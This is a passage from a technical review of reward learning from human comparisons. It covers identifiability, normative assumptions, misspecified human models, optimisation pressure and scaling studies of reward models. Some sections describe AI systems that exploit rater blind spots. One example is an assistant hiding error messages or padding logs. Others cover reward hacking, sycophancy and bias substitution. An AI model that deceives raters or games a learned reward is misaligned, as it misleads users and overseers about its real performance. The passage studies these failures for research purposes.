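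The negated pair is only about as simple as the original, so a simplicity prior could still favour one over the other. If the two minus signs add ten bits in total, the prior favours the original pair by about 1,000 to 1, and no later observation can change those odds. But a programmer can describe a person as maximising a reward or as minimising a loss with about the same amount of code. The choice of language then determines which pair carries the minus signs, so the 1,000 to 1 odds could just as well favour the wrong pair.

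Perhaps the most promising repair is to require a reward to be not just simple but far simpler than the behaviour it explains, with computing time included in the measure. "Win the game" is a very short description of what a strong Go player wants, while a full list of the player's moves in every position would be immense. This requirement rules out a reward that merely repeats the policy, because it is as complex as the policy, and a reward of zero, because it explains nothing. It may work well for highly skilled behaviour. It works less well where people are easily misled, because a simple goal then explains less of what they do, and it still depends on the assumption that people pursue their goals rather than avoid them.

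With ordinary comparison data, a prior that prefers simpler models can strongly favor the wrong reward. In the earlier example, most people preferred a neatly formatted wrong answer to a plain correct one. Xing's model needs two numbers for each option to separate reward from formatting, while Bradley–Terry fits the same choices with one. A preference for fewer parameters therefore selects Bradley–Terry, which treats good formatting as part of what people value and ranks the wrong answer first.

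### Normative assumptions

Observation alone can't supply the missing assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. It is a belief about which rewards are likely or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People plainly share many such assumptions, because they often agree on what a stranger wants and when the stranger has made a mistake, even though the theorem about planners and rewards applies to their inferences too.

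A poker example shows how the inferred reward depends on these assumptions. Alice has a full house and calls rather than folds. She might want to win money, or she might want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by letting him win, which would make her reward in this hand exactly the opposite. Her call fits the first motive if she judged her chances from the cards and expected to win, and the second if she judged them from Bob's confident manner and expected to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the steps of her reasoning could distinguish the two motives, provided that an observer knows what the parts of that reasoning refer to. Interpreting a human brain in this way requires further assumptions.

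The restrictions on the human model in reward learning are also normative assumptions. Requiring β to be non-negative excludes the negated reward, because it assumes that noticing a real advantage never makes people less likely to choose the option that has it. Limiting defaults to 0.5 assumes that habit can explain a narrow majority but not a large one. Shah and colleagues start from the assumption that people plan almost optimally, which is normative too. All of these assumptions may be sensible, and people can argue about them with evidence from psychology or from tasks where the right answer is known, but the comparisons being fitted can't confirm them.

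Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a small set of assumptions about the planner and the reward would let data determine the rest. The example of independent defaults supports this hope on a small scale, since one assumption about the pattern of the defaults was enough to recover the rewards of many options.

### The priors inside a reward model

Reward models contain priors even when nobody specifies one. For instance, a squared penalty on parameters has the same effect on the best fit as a normal prior centred on zero. If a model has separate terms for reward and default, the relative strength of their penalties determines how the log odds are divided between them. Minimising Δ²/s² + η²/t² with Δ + η = 1 gives the expected gaps in the earlier table of defaults. Developers usually tune these penalties to improve predictions on held-out labels, but s = 1 with t = 2 and s = 2 with t =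 1 predict those labels equally well.

Ensembles are a practical substitute for a full posterior. A developer trains several reward models, treats disagreement between them as uncertainty, and lowers a response's reward when the models disagree. This addresses a shortage of data. It makes sense for a response unlike any in the data, because the comparisons barely constrain the models there and they extrapolate differently.

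The members of an ensemble don't disagree about a bias they all learn from the same kind of labels. Suppose a developer fits five Bradley–Terry models to the three-option example, each with its own fresh labels. With 100 labels on each pair, all five rank B above A only about 27% of the time. With 1,000 labels, this happens about 95% of the time, and with 10,000, practically always. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble doesn't help when every member makes the same mistake. The more thoroughly people have compared a set of answers, the more closely the members will agree about them, whether or not people judged the answers on what mattered.

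Pretraining supplies a much richer prior. The language model inside a reward model may have learned the correct dose of a drug from text, even if the annotators don't check it. That knowledge can provide as much evidence as many labels. Take the two drug answers with β = 0.02, where the safer answer is better by 4, and suppose the learner only has to infer whether the gap is 4 or −4. Without a default, each label adds an average of 0.0032 to the log odds in favour of the safer answer. A pretrained model whose knowledge justifies 95% confidence in that answer starts with log odds of 2.94, equivalent to about 920 labels.

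Whether training preserves this knowledge depends on the human model. If people also have the default of −0.2 towards the more familiar format, 47% of them choose the safer answer. A learner that assumes no default then loses an average of 0.0048 from its log odds with each label, and after about 600 labels it has lost all of its initial advantage.

A learner that allows for a default does much better. If its prior for the default is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.2, a share of 47% has two explanations: the safer answer is better and the default is −0.2, or the dangerous answer is better and the default is −0.04. The smaller default is somewhat more likely in advance, so unlimited labels reduce the learner's confidence in the safer answer, but only from 95% to 92%. The learner keeps the correct judgement because it treats the labels as weak evidence about the dose.

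Standard reward model training adjusts the network to predict which answer people choose, instead of carrying out this calculation. The best prediction is 47%, whatever medical information the network contains. A network can encode the right dose in its parameters and still output a higher reward for the wrong one.

Pretrained knowledge also has to be correct where the annotators are wrong. Mistakes that are common among annotators may also be common in the pretraining text, and a confident, familiar style may bias both the annotators and the model. If a pretrained model starts with 95% confidence in the dangerous answer and 53% of people also choose it, the prior and the comparisons agree, so neither a larger ensemble nor more labels will reveal the error.

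## How much harm does the remaining error do?

The harm depends on what developers use the learned reward for and how strongly they optimise it. A wrong reward can lead to the same decisions as the true one, so failing to identify the true reward doesn't by itself show that anything will go wrong. But a reward that is nearly right on average can still lead to very bad decisions. Researchers usually measure the harm by regret, which is how much true reward a system loses by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one.

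### Wrong rewards, right decisions

Two rewards that produce the same data are interchangeable for any purpose in which they also produce the same result. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) uses this criterion to work out which kinds of data suffice for which uses. The paper studies systems, such as robots, that act over many steps and receive a reward at each. An episode's return is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

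Suppose people compare whole episodes and follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Their choices still leave the reward of each step open to a change called potential shaping. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states that end the episode, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, a robot can deliver a parcel directly for a reward of 8, or go through a market, earning 0 on the first leg and 10 on the second. With γ = 0.9 the returns are 8 and 9, so the market route is better. Now set Φ to 20 at the market and 0 elsewhere. The first leg earns 18 and the second earns −10, which looks like a completely different task. But the return is 18 − 0.9 × 10 = 9, exactly as before. The added terms cancel along any route, apart from a constant that depends only on where the robot starts.

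A reward error that preserves the order of outcomes but not the distances between them can make a system choose the wrong action. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing is worth −10. If winning is worth 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the system should take it. If winning is worth 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 on average, so the system should refuse. Someone who never makes a mistake when comparing outcomes will rank winning first, safety second and losing third in both cases, so their choices can't show whether the system should gamble.

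Skalse and colleagues point out that random mistakes help here, because under Bradley–Terry their frequency reveals how much better one answer is than the other. This information is lost if evaluators' attention varies in unknown ways, so a developer may know which answer is best but not whether a chatbot should guess what an ambiguous request means or ask the user. If a right guess is worth 1, a question 0 and a wrong guess −1, guessing is better than asking when the guess is right more than half the time. If a wrong guess is worth −9, the guess must be right more than 90% of the time.

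The next table lists changes that comparisons can fail to detect. The first applies when people compare clips of equal length.

| Change to the reward | Harmless if | Can do harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every step | All episodes have the same length | Episodes can end early |
| Potential shaping | The discount factor stays the same | The discount factor changes |
| Change the returns but keep their order | Every action has a certain outcome | Actions are gambles |
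| Change rewards for steps that can't happen in training | Those steps remain impossible | A new environment allows them |

In a task with a reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches a goal, adding 2 to every step's reward makes each step worth +1, so the best plan is never to reach the goal. A chatbot that gives a single answer can't choose how many steps to take, which is why the free constant in Bradley–Terry was harmless there. In the parcel example, if γ drops to 0.5, the direct route becomes better under the true reward, by 8 to 5, but the market route scores higher under the shaped reward, by 13 to 8.

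These results describe the best case, because Skalse and colleagues assume that the human model is correct.

### Small errors in the human model

Models of people are never exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for demonstrations, where the learner watches what a person does. It assumes that the correct model would identify a unique reward, which separates the question from the ambiguities above.

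Their first result is that when actions vary continuously, a small error in the assumed model of how people act can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any such model, any set of demonstrations and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model, measured by KL divergence, in every state and for every reward. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible error.

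The proof relies on a person with a very peculiar bias. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner infers from a choice of 0.9 that they like high numbers. The person behaves as the learner assumes, except that if they like numbers very close to 0, they are a billion times more likely than assumed to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. The correct inference from 0.9 is then that they like low numbers. If the interval is a trillionth wide, such a person picks a number in it less than once in a thousand choices, so the learner's model almost matches their actual behavior. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the learner happened to observe.

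Their positive result rules out such spikes by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if raising the reward of chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never brings vanilla back. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most

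(2/c) · D,

where D is the average KL divergence, at the true reward, between how the person acts and how the model predicts they will act. Halving the model's error halves the bound.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues supported this. They simulated short-sighted or overconfident people controlling a robot in a small grid, and people still learning to land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. In each case, smaller errors in the human model went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 real people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and trained a program to imitate them. The inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed human model moved from near-optimal play towards this imitation. However, the unknown reward in every task was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so a bias had few ways to distort it.

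The same reasoning gives a much weaker bound for comparisons with weak attention. In Xing's model, the curvature with respect to the reward gap is β² times q(1 − q), where q is the choice probability, so c can't exceed β²/4. For the two drug answers, where β = 0.02, the multiplier 2/c is at least 20,000. If the default is also unknown, the curvature is zero in one direction, so there is no bound.

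A developer also can't check from the comparisons that D is small, because D measures the model's error at the true reward, which the developer doesn't know. The true gap between the drug answers is 4, so Bradley–Terry predicts that 98% of people will choose the safer one, but only 52% do. D is about 1.2, which is very large. But a fitted gap of 0.08 reproduces the 52%, so the comparisons don't reveal the error.

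### When a false human model is good enough

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study three standard models of a demonstrator, one that always acts optimally and two that add different kinds of randomness. For each model, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how the demonstrator's behaviour may differ from it without leading to faulty inferences about the reward. They also review evidence that some errors are much worse than others, and that being wrong about which options a person was choosing between, for instance, can be catastrophic.

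Their conditions concern demonstrations, but the idea of tolerable error carries over to comparisons. Suppose the learner models the choices produced by a reward R as f(R), while people with true reward R\* produce choices h(R\*). If some reward fits these choices perfectly, the learner ends up with an R′ for which f(R′) = h(R\*). The false model is harmless for a given use if every such R′ gives the same result as R\* in that use.

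If β is the same for every comparison and there are no defaults, Bradley–Terry learns βR\*, which gives the same best answer as R\* and the same decision about any gamble. In RLHF, using βR\* instead of R\* has the same effect as changing the penalty weight from τ to τ/β, so with β = 0.5 the language model stays closer to the reference model than intended. Developers can correct for this when they tune τ.

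If each option also has its own attraction b, the learned reward is βR\* + b, and the harm depends on the size of b. In the earlier example, neat formatting worth 1 put the wrong answer ahead of the plain correct one, but formatting worth 0.3 would not have. The human model would still be false and the reward unidentifiable, but a system would choose correctly between those two answers. With uneven attention, there may be no R′ that fits perfectly, and the harm depends on whether the pseudo-true reward gives the right result.

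### Judging decisions instead of rewards

People who compare clips of behaviour may care about how good the decisions were, as well as what happened during the clip. For example, suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips earn −2, so a learner that assumes people add up the rewards predicts that they will choose each clip equally often. Most people would surely prefer the first. In the second clip, the robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so the clip has a regret of 4, measured against the best possible behaviour from the same starting point.

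*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* tests both accounts on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who watched clips of a delivery van after learning what each outcome was worth in dollars. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing, so data can show that the summed-reward model is false.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward. With perfect inference, the learner recovers each action's advantage, which is how much worse the action is than the best one available in that state. The best actions have an advantage of 0, and all others have a negative advantage. A system that treats these numbers as rewards can earn at most 0 in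 total, and it earns 0 only by taking a best action at every step. The optimal behaviour is therefore the same as under the reward the developer meant to learn, even though the learned function is different.

Estimation errors can mislead a robot that maximizes the sum of its learned advantages. Going round a four-step loop wastes four steps, so its true advantages add up to −4. If each learned advantage is too high by 0.5, the loop scores −2 and the robot still heads for the goal. If each is too high by 1.5, the loop scores +2 and the robot circles forever. Comparisons of equally long clips can't distinguish these two errors, but the developer can avoid the problem by having the robot take the action with the highest learned advantage in each state instead. Knox and colleagues recommend this simpler method and argue that the usual training of chatbots already does something similar.

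With human data, the wrong assumption did little damage once there were enough preferences. From about 180 preferences upwards, both models led to near-optimal deliveries, although the regret model usually did slightly better. With about 90 or fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. But the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward model, and without that batch the model performed worse than driving at random. Its success therefore depended partly on which comparisons people made, as well as on how many.

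### Raters who see only part of what happened

The consequences are worse when the system can influence what raters see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) suppose that raters see only some of what a system did and form a belief about the rest. The raters then choose between episodes according to the Bradley–Terry model, using the return they expect under that belief. Standard training on these choices produces a reward function that measures how good each episode looks to raters. If the same events always produce the same observations, training on unlimited comparisons produces a policy that maximises this apparent return.

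In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Say a visible failure is worth −5, leaving the computer untouched is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −6, because the user now has a fault they don't know about. A rater who sees a log with no error message can't tell whether the computer is untouched or has a hidden failure. If they think there is a 90% chance that it is untouched, they value the log at −0.6. Hiding the error then looks better than showing it by 4.4, when it is actually worse by 1. A rater who puts the chance at 10% values the log at −5.4, so hiding the error looks worse than showing it.

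Lang and colleagues prove that when such training produces a suboptimal policy, the policy inflates its apparent performance, sacrifices performance on the real task to make a good impression, or does both. Apparent return minus true return equals the raters' average overestimation minus their average underestimation. The learned policy has an apparent return at least as high as the truly best policy's and a lower true return, so this difference must be larger for the learned policy. Either overestimation has gone up, as with the hidden error, or underestimation has gone down, as when an assistant fills the log with needless detail to prove that it worked.

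Bradley–Terry fits these choices perfectly, as it did when neat formatting attracted people. Here, though, the system can create the misleading appearance itself and has an incentive to do so.

A learner can try to correct for raters' beliefs if those beliefs are known. Lang and colleagues show that the comparisons then sometimes determine the return up to a constant, but in other cases leave enough ambiguity to allow arbitrarily high regret. With the 90% rater above, a clean log reveals only a weighted average of the values of an untouched computer and a hidden failure. Values of 0 and −6 give −0.6, but so do −1 and 3, which would make the hidden failure the better outcome. Lang and colleagues' experiments show that modelling raters' beliefs can improve performance, but a developer first has to find out what those beliefs are.

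### How optimisation enlarges a small error

A reward model that is accurate on average can still be dangerous to optimise, because that average covers the answers in its training data and optimisation changes which answers the system gives. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small differences between the learned and true reward, so they bound the error in the reward but do not guarantee performance in new environments.

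The same thing can happen with a single prompt. Suppose ordinary answers have a true reward and a learned reward of 0, but one answer in a thousand is harmful, with a true reward of −2 and a learned reward of 8. The average error is 10/1,000, or 0.01, and about 99.8% of random pairs contain no harmful answer, so a test on random pairs would hardly detect the problem. RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/τ) and rescales, which gives these results.

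| Penalty weight τ | Share of harmful answers | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | −0.002 |
| 4 | 0.7% | −0.015 |
| 2 | 5% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 75% | −1.50 |
| 0.5 | 99.99% | −2.00 |

Every row uses the same reward model and differs only in the strength of optimisation. When τ falls from 2 to 1, a failure that was rare becomes the usual answer.

If training makes no answer more than C times as likely, the average error under the new policy is at most C times the average error under the old one. Training at τ = 1 makes the harmful answer about 750 times as likely. A gentler method draws n answers from the original model and returns the one with the highest learned reward, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely. With n = 16, the system gives the harmful answer 1.6% of the time. The drawback is that a rare, excellent answer also becomes at most 16 times as likely.

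More labels on the rare answers would correct random overestimates, but not overestimates caused by a hidden error or a persuasive format. Optimisation is most harmful when the overestimates have one of these two causes, because it makes the overrated answers common.

### Choosing for the worst compatible reward

When several rewards fit the data, developers usually pick one and act as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose considering all of them. For each possible decision, the developer finds the compatible reward under which it would do worst, then chooses the decision whose worst case is least bad. This method also measures how bad the outcome could be, whereas Skalse and colleagues' criterion only classifies an ambiguity as harmless or not.

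Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences that any compatible reward allows, M and m, and reports the midpoint, (M + m)/2, so the error is at most (M − m)/2. In their small example, six pieces of feedback about a simulated person allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The midpoint was 0.20 and the true difference was 0.39. The worst-case error was 0.82 for the midpoint, compared with 1.64 for an arbitrary compatible reward. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that, with enough data, the error is very likely to exceed the (M − m)/2 bound by no more than any chosen margin. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

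The guarantee can be valid without determining which policy to choose. Alice's range includes zero, so the feedback doesn't show which policy she prefers. The developer needs more informative feedback or stronger assumptions to narrow the range.

Caution can also do harm. In the earlier example where 55% of people chose A, defaults of up to 0.5 meant that A could be anywhere from 3 worse than B to 7 better. Choosing A risks a regret of 3 and choosing B a regret of 7, so the robust choice between them is A. Now add the option of referring the user to an expert, and suppose this is always worth 1 less than the better answer. Referring then has a regret of 1 in every case, so the robust choice is always to refer. But if A is actually better by 0.2, even choosing the wrong answer would lose only 0.2, a fifth of what referring loses.

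The set of compatible rewards also has to contain the true one. If defaults are unrestricted, the set contains every reward, including the true one, as the non-identification proof showed, so the comparisons don't influence the choice. A developer who rules out defaults gets a small set and a strong guarantee that may be false. In the drug comparison where a familiar format led 53% of people to choose the dangerous answer, every reward in that smaller set ranks the dangerous answer first. The robust choice would therefore be the dangerous answer, with a worst-case regret of zero over the set.

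## What have larger reward models and datasets achieved?

Larger reward models and datasets have made learned rewards much better at recognising correct answers to questions that can be checked, such as maths problems and coding tasks. The studies from 2025 and 2026 do not show that size or extra labels alone removed a bias the raters shared. When researchers separated the effects of label quantity and quality, most of the gain came from filtering the labels or having people check answers more carefully.

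### What a benchmark score measures

A reward model benchmark contains groups of answers with one marked as the best in each group, and the score is how often the model gives that answer the highest reward. The best answer may be determined by held-out labels, which are choices by people similar to those who supplied the training data. It may also be determined by an outside standard, such as a known solution to a maths problem, a test that code must pass, or a review by an expert with time to check.

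Only a standard independent of the raters can show whether training removed their bias. In the earlier example, 62% of people preferred a neatly formatted wrong answer to a plain correct one. A reward model that prefers the wrong answer therefore scores 62% against held-out labels, while one that prefers the correct answer scores 38%. Their scores against the verified answer are 0% and 100%. A developer who selects models by their agreement with raters will choose the biased one, and a larger test set makes that choice more certain.

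Some studies use another AI model to define the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A fixed 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. One type of formula fitted the results well across model sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods. The formula helps developers predict how scale makes up for a shortage of data, but the labeller in this design has no preferences that its labels fail to express.

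*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained language models using judges that give their verdicts in words and range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In a rough fit, each doubling of the judge's size added 136 Elo points to the trained model's rating if the judge answered directly and 116 if it reasoned first. The gains were less regular for reasoning judges, and the 14-billion-parameter one did worse than the 8-billion-parameter one. The ratings use a "gold" standard, so they measure progress towards that standard, including any biases it has.

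### Fifteen million forum votes

The best evidence for scale comes from *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They formed about 15 million pairs of answers to the same question on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on these pairs and tracked the loss on 12 test sets as the training data grew.

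On three sets of deliberately flawed answers, which contained factual errors or missed the point of the question, training on more votes steadily reduced the loss for models of every size. More votes also improved the largest model on all six sets with verified answers, which covered maths, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following. The middle model improved slightly on two of these and got worse on some harder ones, and the smallest improved on none. On sets labelled by preference, more votes didn't reduce the loss for any model, whether the labels came from Chatbot Arena users, trained annotators or GPT-4.

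Wang and colleagues suggest that the known weaknesses of reward models may stem from too little training data. The first two groups of results, both measured against outside standards, support this suggestion. They are also consistent with the identifiability argument, which allows for more votes helping in some cases. People voting on a programming answer can often run the code, so their attention is probably high and the majority is usually right. More votes then bring the learned reward closer to the truth. The results don't show what happens on questions where most voters are wrong. All three models learned from the same votes, so the largest model's advantage must come from the network itself, including what it learned in pretraining, rather than from extra information in the labels.

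The lack of progress on preference labels is harder to interpret, because a flat loss could mean either that the model failed to learn what people value or that it stopped sharing some of their biases. Wang and colleagues found that their reward models became less sensitive to style with scale, while Arena users and GPT-4 were sensitive to it. After they adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the middle one on Arena votes, but more training data still brought no improvement. The adjustment made little difference to the results on trained annotators' labels, so length and formatting don't explain why those results were flat.

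Wang and colleagues also measured reliance on length directly, using held-out forum votes. Early in training, the model correctly predicted 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With training, accuracy rose on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer and stayed roughly level on the others. The model's predictions correlated less with length as data and model size increased, but still more than the votes did.

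They interpret the remaining difference as over-reliance on length, but some difference would remain even for a model that predicted the votes as well as possible. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the votes in every pair. The best prediction is then always the longer answer, so the predictions have a correlation of 1 with length, while the individual votes have a correlation of only 0.2. Scale can remove a preference for length that the votes don't support, but not the voters' own preference for length, which is part of what the model is learning to predict.

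### More labels or better ones?

The source of the votes mattered even when the quantity was the same. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Accuracy on verified answers was 62.1% with StackExchange, 59.4% with Reddit and 57.7% with Quora.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied filtering in more detail. They collected 40 million pairs from public datasets, filtered them to 26 million and trained eight Bradley–Terry reward models on those 26 million. The table shows the accuracy of the four models built on the Qwen3 family.

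| Parameters | Arena votes | Verified answers | Better answer has the plainer style | Hard problems (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 65.3% | 68.3% | 54.8% | 67.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 67.6% | 70.5% | 59.7% | 72.9% |
| 4 billion | 69.5% | 74.7% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| 8 billion | 70.6% | 75.1% | 70.1% | 73.4% |

Only the first column uses raters' labels. The third column comes from RM-Bench, which includes pairs whose worse answer is longer or more elaborately formatted. The rise from 54.8% to 70.1% is therefore progress against a bias toward such answers. Scale helped less on JudgeBench, where the smallest and largest models both scored 82.1% on maths problems, and scored 66.3% and 67.3% respectively on reasoning.

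Better data improved scores on the style test more than model size did. An earlier Skywork model built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 49.3%, and a competing model with 70 billion parameters scored 54.0%. The new model built on the same Llama version scored 86.5%.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether quantity alone could explain such gains. Using an early version of the dataset, they found that adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve their starting model. Adding filtered pairs kept improving it, and about 290,000 of them were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

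In another experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions. The starting model's average benchmark score was 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it to 71.4. When the annotators also received a description of what to look for, the score reached 72.1. When a protocol required them to check factual claims with a search engine and test code by running it, the score reached 74.2. Beforehand, the three sets had given results that differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain in the first condition may not be a real improvement.

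The average includes some tests based on people's preferences, so it doesn't measure only the removal of bias. But the experiment fits Xing's account of attention well, since checking the answers raises β for that comparison. So the labels that helped most were a different kind of data from ordinary comparisons.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around outside standards, with 1,865 prompts and usually one right answer among four. A program checks whether an answer follows an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u", and people checked every maths item by hand. The standard for factual accuracy is weaker because it relies on agreement between two language models, which can make the same mistake, and on spot checks by the researchers.

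Malik and colleagues built their own reward models on two sizes of Llama 3.1. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised accuracy from 74.3% to 81.3% on factual questions and from 61.7% to 69.9% on maths. It brought no visible gain in three other areas, where accuracy fell from 44.4% to 41.9% on precise instructions, from 89.6% to 88.4% on safety and from 90.7% to 86.5% on recognising off-topic answers. The drop on precise instructions could easily be chance, since that part of the test has only 160 prompts.

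A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee a good result when developers train a language model on the reward. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results in RLHF. Malik and colleagues found that results can drop sharply when the reward model and the language model come from different model families.

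### Length, confidence and agreement

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on particular biases. The preference for longer answers is old and appears in people's labels as well as in reward models. Findeis and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose by the single rule of preferring the longer answer, and it matched about 57% of the choices in both Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people prefer.

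Confident tone is especially closely linked to limited attention. Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that people are less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text, so an answer's tone affects how well their choices reflect its real quality. Leng and colleagues (2025) showed that reward models score an otherwise identical answer higher when it includes a higher numerical confidence rating.

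Current reward models still have such biases. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit by Wang and coauthors (2026) of the Skywork model that scored 86.5% on the style test. The auditors rewrote answers without changing their length. Of 17 features, they found 10 that the reward model favoured but a language model acting as judge disfavoured. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. Raters surely don't want triple spaces, so this preference probably comes from poor generalisation, which more varied data could correct. The preference for fabricated quotations could instead come from raters who didn't check them.

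*RewardExplainer* (2026) found that another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, appeared to favour redundant elaboration, polished language and numerical statements of uncertainty. To reduce such biases, the researchers kept the preferred answer in each pair and had GPT-4o add the suspect feature to the rejected one without changing its substance. Training three reward models on these pairs improved their scores on two bias tests and largely preserved their general accuracy. *BiasReducer* (2026) similarly uses controlled rewrites to study attributes such as length, confidence, hedging and agreement with the user. Such rewrites add the assumption that the feature has no value of its own, which the original comparisons couldn't establish.

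More capable models may even be more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes tests of 12 leading models in which the larger ones were more sycophantic because they were better at inferring what users believed. These tests covered assistants rather than reward models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links assistants' sycophancy to reward models by proving that optimisation increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original language model's high-reward answers.

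### When correcting one bias strengthens another

Developers often remove biases one at a time, for example by subtracting a penalty for length. Lamparth and colleagues show that this can shift optimisation pressure to another feature the reward model also favours. They call this reward bias substitution.

The argument starts from two invariances. First, the data leave the reward partly undetermined, so a feature that merely accompanies quality can look like quality itself. Second, adding a constant to every reward for a given prompt does not change the result of RLHF, but changing the reward's scale does, so two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different language models.

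A typical correction estimates how strongly the reward depends on length in a fixed set of test answers and subtracts that contribution. This necessarily removes the dependence in the test set. But training moves the language model towards other answers, in which length may correlate with different features.

In a simplified version of the setting in their proof, the learned reward is the sum of length, confidence and accuracy, but only accuracy has real value. Among the original model's answers, each feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Longer answers tend to be less confident (correlation −0.5) and more accurate (correlation 0.5), while confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. With τ = 1, training raises each feature's average by the sum of its covariances with the three features in the reward.

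| Average after training | Original reward | Length removed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1.5 | 1 |

Rewarding length had kept confidence down, because long answers contained more hedging. Without the length term, the model became more confident and less accurate. If longer answers had instead been less accurate, with a correlation of −0.5, removing the length term would have raised accuracy from 0.5 to 1.

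Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test set includes the true reward of every answer. They construct four language models for which the same correction gives identical test results but different outcomes after training. The proof relies on the test answers having a different distribution from the language model's own answers. If developers test on the model's own answers and know τ, they can estimate the outcome by reweighting those answers, but the estimate is unreliable when training favours answers that the model rarely gives.

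In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained against the audited Skywork reward model. Each answer lost λ points of reward for every 100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the training was run four times for each of three values of λ.

| Penalty λ | Average length in tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-question accuracy | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
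| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but on open questions the model became less accurate and more confident. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed these problems. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence close to where they started, which suggests the penalty caused these changes.

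The drop in accuracy is large, but it varied between runs, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% at λ = 8. The evidence that pressure moved specifically to confidence is weaker, because stated confidence rose by only four points and Lamparth and colleagues didn't test directly whether the reward depended more on confidence after training. The experiment also covers only one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

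A length penalty might also lead a model to substitute sycophancy for length, because endorsing what a user did can take fewer words. Eight language models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. The answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. In the training experiment, though, the penalty didn't significantly change how often the model abandoned its answers when a user objected.

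Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections for length by having five reward models choose the best of 64 answers. A calibration method by Huang and colleagues (2025) reduced the average strength of the overall correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 on general prompts. But the models choose only between answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, accuracy on maths problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The method from *One Bias After Another* (2026), which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's internal representation, did better. On general prompts, it improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models and worsened them for the fifth.

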